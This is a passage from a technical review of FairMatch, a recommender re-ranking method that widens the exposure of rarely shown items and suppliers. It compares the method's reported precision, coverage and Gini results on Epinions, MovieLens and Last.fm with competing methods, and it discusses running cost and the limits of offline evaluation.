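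Li and colleagues criticize re-ranking methods for building in one fixed idea of fairness. Like FairMatch, their method leaves the base recommender unchanged, but it trains a small neural network to adjust the recommender's scores towards a chosen target. The target can be, for example, equal exposure or exposure in proportion to each supplier's catalogue size. It also balances exposure separately between groups of suppliers and within each group, because a good overall score can hide large differences at either level.

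Like the item version of FairMatch, other current methods try to help suppliers by promoting rarely shown items. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) describes this approach as indirect and contrasts it with methods that build a fairness measure into the recommendation process. It also covers a newer approach, FairAgent, which uses fairness measures as rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

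Some re-rankers guarantee suppliers more than an equal chance of exposure. Li and colleagues describe one, FairRec, that guarantees every supplier a minimum amount. FairMatch has no such minimum, so a supplier like the owner of film C can still get no exposure.

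## What the experiments found

Mansoury and colleagues tested FairMatch on items alone in 2020 and on items and suppliers in 2021. Both tests were offline, meaning they used records of past choices and did not show the recommendations to users.

### The 2020 tests on items

Mansoury and colleagues used data from the review site Epinions, with 5,531 users and 4,287 items, and from MovieLens, with 6,040 users and 3,706 films. The Epinions data is much sparser, with an average of 34 rated items per user, compared with 166 in MovieLens.

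The base recommenders were UserKNN and ListRankMF, a method that learns hidden factors for users and items. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the ratings into five parts and hiding each part in turn. FairMatch chose ten items from long lists of 20, 50 or 100.

The experiments compared FairMatch with two competing methods, discrepancy minimization and FA\*IR. Discrepancy minimization, by Antikacioglu and Ravi, sets a target number of appearances for each item. FA\*IR guarantees a minimum share of each list to a protected group. It was originally a tool for groups such as job applicants, but here the protected group was the less popular items. The experiments also included two deliberately crude controls. Random picked ten items from the long list by chance, and Reverse took the bottom ten.

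On Epinions, UserKNN alone had a precision of 0.045 and covered 46.4% of the catalogue. Re-ranking its lists gave these results:

| Length of long list | FairMatch: precision | FairMatch: coverage | Discrepancy minimization: precision | Discrepancy minimization: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.044 | 67.0% | 0.044 | 64.1% |
| 50 | 0.038 | 90.8% | 0.041 | 84.3% |
| 100 | 0.029 | 98.1% | 0.037 | 95.4% |

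With long lists of 20 items, FairMatch raised coverage by about 20 percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy. With lists of 100, it covered nearly every item but lost 36% of the hits. Discrepancy minimization lost half as many hits, 18%, and still covered 95.4% of items.

FairMatch clearly did better than random selection. With long lists of 50 items, Random covered 65.7% of the items at a precision of 0.023, both lower than FairMatch's results. Picking at random from each long list still gives many places to items that appear on many of those lists.

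The paper says it compares settings with "more of less, the same precision loss", which is true of some of the MovieLens results but not always of the Epinions results. With ListRankMF on MovieLens, FairMatch and discrepancy minimization had identical precision for long lists of 50 (0.138) and 100 (0.130). FairMatch covered slightly more films, 30.0% against 28.4% for lists of 50 and 40.2% against 38.1% for lists of 100. Discrepancy minimization spread the recommendations more evenly, with Gini indexes of 0.801 against 0.836 and 0.764 against 0.834, as one would expect from a method that aims at a target for every item.

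With UserKNN on MovieLens, discrepancy minimization also had higher coverage than FairMatch. For long lists of 50, it covered 19.2% of the films and FairMatch covered 18.6%, both at a precision of 0.184. For lists of 100, its precision was also higher, at 0.180 compared with 0.170 for FairMatch.

These results are hard to reproduce exactly because the tables don't list the α used for each one. The paper's statements about whether a higher or lower α favours accuracy are contradictory, which makes the missing values harder to guess.

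### The 2021 tests on suppliers

For the second study, Mansoury and colleagues replaced Epinions with music data from Last.fm, converting each user's play count for an album into a rating. They used three base recommenders, BPR, NCF and UserKNN, and long lists of 50 items. This time they split the data only once, into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so how much the results would vary between splits is unknown.

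The study compared FairMatch with the earlier methods and two others, xQuAD and ProbPolicy. xQuAD, which comes from web search, balances popular and less popular items within each user's list. ProbPolicy, the only comparison method designed for suppliers, balances relevance against variety, favouring lists whose suppliers range from well known to obscure.

FairMatch did best on MovieLens with BPR:

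| Method | Precision | Suppliers shown at least once | Suppliers shown at least five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR alone | 0.332 | 41.8% | 27.6% |
| xQuAD | 0.322 | 45.1% | 32.4% |
| FairMatch, item version | 0.322 | 53.6% | 35.5% |
| Discrepancy minimization | 0.314 | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| FairMatch, supplier version | 0.311 | 57.8% | 41.0% |
| FA\*IR | 0.306 | 40.0% | 29.6% |
| ProbPolicy | 0.289 | 45.1% | 34.3% |

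The supplier version of FairMatch raised the number of film-makers shown to at least one user from about 710 to 982, out of 1,699. The average number of hits in a ten-film list fell from 3.32 to 3.11, about one fewer for every five users. Discrepancy minimization lost nearly as much precision and showed far fewer film-makers.

The item version produced most of this gain without using information about suppliers, and it lost only half as much precision. This is unsurprising because most film-makers in the data have only one film.

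The supplier version made a bigger difference on Last.fm. With UserKNN, it showed 89.5% of the artists at least once, against 75.1% for the item version, and its precision was higher (0.073 against 0.062).

### Shown once or shown often

In all six combinations of dataset and base recommender, one of the two versions of FairMatch showed more suppliers at least once than any serious competing method did. The study also used a stricter measure that counts only suppliers shown at least five times.

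On Last.fm with UserKNN, the supplier version raised the share of artists shown at least once from 58.8% to 89.5%, but on the stricter count, the share shown at least five times, it only went from 25.7% to 26.6%. About 880 more artists appeared at least once, and about 26 more appeared at least five times. The number of artists shown one to four times nearly doubled, from roughly 950 to 1,800.

FA\*IR had almost the same precision, 0.074 against 0.073. It showed fewer artists in total (73.0%), but it showed many more artists at least five times (35.1%).

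With UserKNN, FairMatch reduced the share of albums shown at least five times, from 12.7% for UserKNN alone to 12.3% with the supplier version and 10.2% with the item version. FairMatch takes places from frequently shown albums and gives other albums only one or two each, so some albums that had just reached five probably dropped below it.

Showing an item or supplier five times is much harder on Last.fm than on MovieLens. The lists for the 2,000 Last.fm users have 20,000 places in total, about three per album and seven per artist, so no method could show more than 59% of the albums five times. The MovieLens lists have 60,400 places, about 20 per film and 36 per film-maker. A film that appears five times there still gets only a quarter of an equal share.

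Mansoury and colleagues therefore repeated the count with thresholds from 1 to 20 appearances. On MovieLens with BPR, FairMatch's supplier version covered more films than discrepancy minimization at thresholds up to eight, and fewer above that. It covered more film-makers at every threshold, so FairMatch doesn't always widen coverage by giving each one only a few appearances.

The study also sorted items into ten groups by their original visibility and measured the percentage change in each. Both versions increased the visibility of the lowest groups and slightly reduced that of the highest. With UserKNN on MovieLens, the middle groups gained more than the lowest ones. Percentages make small gains in the lowest groups look large, though, because a film that goes from one list to three has gained 200%.

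### What FairMatch cost in accuracy

The abstract of the 2021 paper describes the remaining relevance as "acceptable". How much precision FairMatch lost depended heavily on the data:

| Data and base recommender | Item version | Supplier version |
|---|---|---|
| Last.fm, BPR | −5% | −2% |
| Last.fm, NCF | −20% | −11% |
| Last.fm, UserKNN | −23% | −9% |
| MovieLens, BPR | −3% | −6% |
| MovieLens, NCF | −4% | −6% |
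| MovieLens, UserKNN | 0% | +8% |

FairMatch did worst in its item version on Last.fm with NCF, where precision fell from 0.080 to 0.064 and coverage rose from 63.8% to 72.9%. Discrepancy minimization reached 72.3% coverage with a precision of 0.079. Random reached 74.0% with a precision of 0.056, so FairMatch ended up closer to Random than to the original recommendations. The paper says that precision losses were matched here too, but discrepancy minimization lost about 1% and FairMatch lost 20%, so the comparison favours FairMatch on every other measure.

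The poor results on Last.fm may be due to the flaw in the published capacity formulas, which forces extra selections there but not on MovieLens. They could also be due to the choice of λ, which the paper doesn't list for each result.

The mismatch in precision sometimes puts FairMatch at a disadvantage. On MovieLens with BPR, ProbPolicy lost 13% of its precision, twice as much as FairMatch's supplier version, yet reached fewer film-makers. A fairer test would plot every method's results across all its settings and compare them at the same precision. The paper has such plots only for FairMatch.

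xQuAD was a stronger competitor on MovieLens with NCF. It lost under 1% of the precision and had the most even distribution over film-makers, with a Gini index of 0.752 against 0.777 for the supplier version. FairMatch still showed more film-makers at least once (62.0% against 55.6%) and at least five times (44.6% against 41.0%), but it gave up 6% of the precision to do so.

The 8% gain in precision with UserKNN on MovieLens is odd. The paper does not explain it, and its table contradicts its claim that all the re-rankers lost some precision. UserKNN was a weak starting point in this test, with a precision of 0.190 and coverage of 16.1%. Even the bottom ten films of every long list covered only 23.8% of the catalogue, so any re-ranker had a limited range of films to choose from. BPR without re-ranking had a precision of 0.332 and covered 39.2%, so switching the base recommender to BPR would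 have helped far more than adding FairMatch.

Mansoury and colleagues mark many of the differences as statistically significant by McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each of two methods shows a given artist. They don't explain how they applied the test to the Gini index, which isn't a yes-or-no outcome.

As intended, lowering λ in FairMatch from 1 to 0 traded precision for better results on the exposure measures, for both items and suppliers. Extending the long lists from 50 to 100 items improved exposure further, especially coverage, but lost more accuracy. The researchers report the same patterns for final lists of 5, 15 and 20 items.

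### Running cost

FairMatch is also slower than its rivals, as Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge. For a graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ links, one push-relabel run takes at most on the order of $V^2E$ steps. FairMatch repeats the run after each round of selections. Every round except the last removes at least one item, so there can't be more rounds than nodes, and the total is at most

$$O(V^3E)$$

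The two earlier flow methods solve their problem once. On MovieLens with long lists of 50 items, the graph has 302,000 links and up to about 9,100 nodes. The worst-case bound greatly overstates the running time, because the graph shrinks as FairMatch removes items and push-relabel rarely needs its worst-case time. Neither paper reports measured running times.

Much of this computation may be avoidable. As long as no sink link fills up, a program can find the candidates without computing a flow, by adding up each item's link weights in one pass over the links per round. This shortcut follows from the papers' formulas, but the papers do not mention it.

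### What offline tests miss

People mostly choose things they have heard of, so the hidden test data contain many popular items and few rare ones. Suppose a user would enjoy both a blockbuster and an obscure film but has heard only of the blockbuster. Recommending the obscure film then counts as a miss, although it may be the more useful suggestion.

Mansoury and colleagues make this point about their own results. The measured losses therefore probably overstate the harm to users, by an unknown amount. Some of the promoted items will be good finds that the data can't confirm, and others will be bad recommendations. The researchers left experiments with real users to future work.

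Studies of other methods suggest users may not mind. In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*, Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) asked 40 Spotify users to choose five songs from each of three personalized lists of 25. One list came from an ordinary recommender, one from FA\*IR at nearly full strength, and one from a method that matches each listener's usual mix of popular and rare songs. FA\*IR raised the share of rarely played songs from zero to 81%.

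Participants noticed that the FA\*IR songs were less popular and less familiar, but their satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the lists. Unfamiliar songs lowered the perceived quality of a list but also raised it by helping people discover music. However, the task was to explore new music, and none of the participants had mainstream taste. With only 40 people, the study could also have missed a moderate drop in satisfaction.

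Ungruh and colleagues also describe Klimashevskaia and colleagues' live test, on a film service, of the method that matches each user's usual mix of popular and rare films. Users interacted with lists that contained more rare films about as often as with lists that contained fewer.

The long-term effects of FairMatch are just as uncertain. Its developers didn't include it in their simulation of how popularity bias grows over time. In principle it could slow that growth, because a rarely shown item that gets more exposure can collect new ratings and then be recommended more often without re-ranking.

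*Bypassing the Popularity Bias* (2024) describes a live system that used a method called InvR to insert rarely shown items until each had reached a minimum exposure. Over several months, InvR supplied only about 40% of that minimum on average, and the main recommender supplied the rest. Placing the items higher in the list gave them much more exposure but significantly hurt the business measures. Many of the items that FairMatch promotes appear only a few times, which may be too little for the main recommender to start showing them too.

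### Later comparisons

Only FairMatch's developers appear to have tested its performance. Later researchers have tended to compare other re-rankers. For example, Rampisela re-ranks recommendations for MovieLens and for Jester, a collection of joke ratings, using Borda Count, COMBMNZ and Greedy Substitution.

Even a later paper co-written by Mansoury leaves FairMatch out of its comparison. *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) presents PopSteer, which reduces popularity bias by adjusting a recommender's internal representation of each user. The paper compares PopSteer with five published re-ranking methods, including FA\*IR, and with random selection. On MovieLens and a set of beer reviews, PopSteer gave better coverage and a lower Gini index than all of them at similar accuracy. On Yelp restaurant reviews, two of the other methods improved exposure more but lost more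 accuracy.

The stricter way of counting coverage has remained in use more than the FairMatch algorithm has. Ahmadov and Mansoury define coverage as the share of items that appear at least five times, and they don't report the older count of items shown once.
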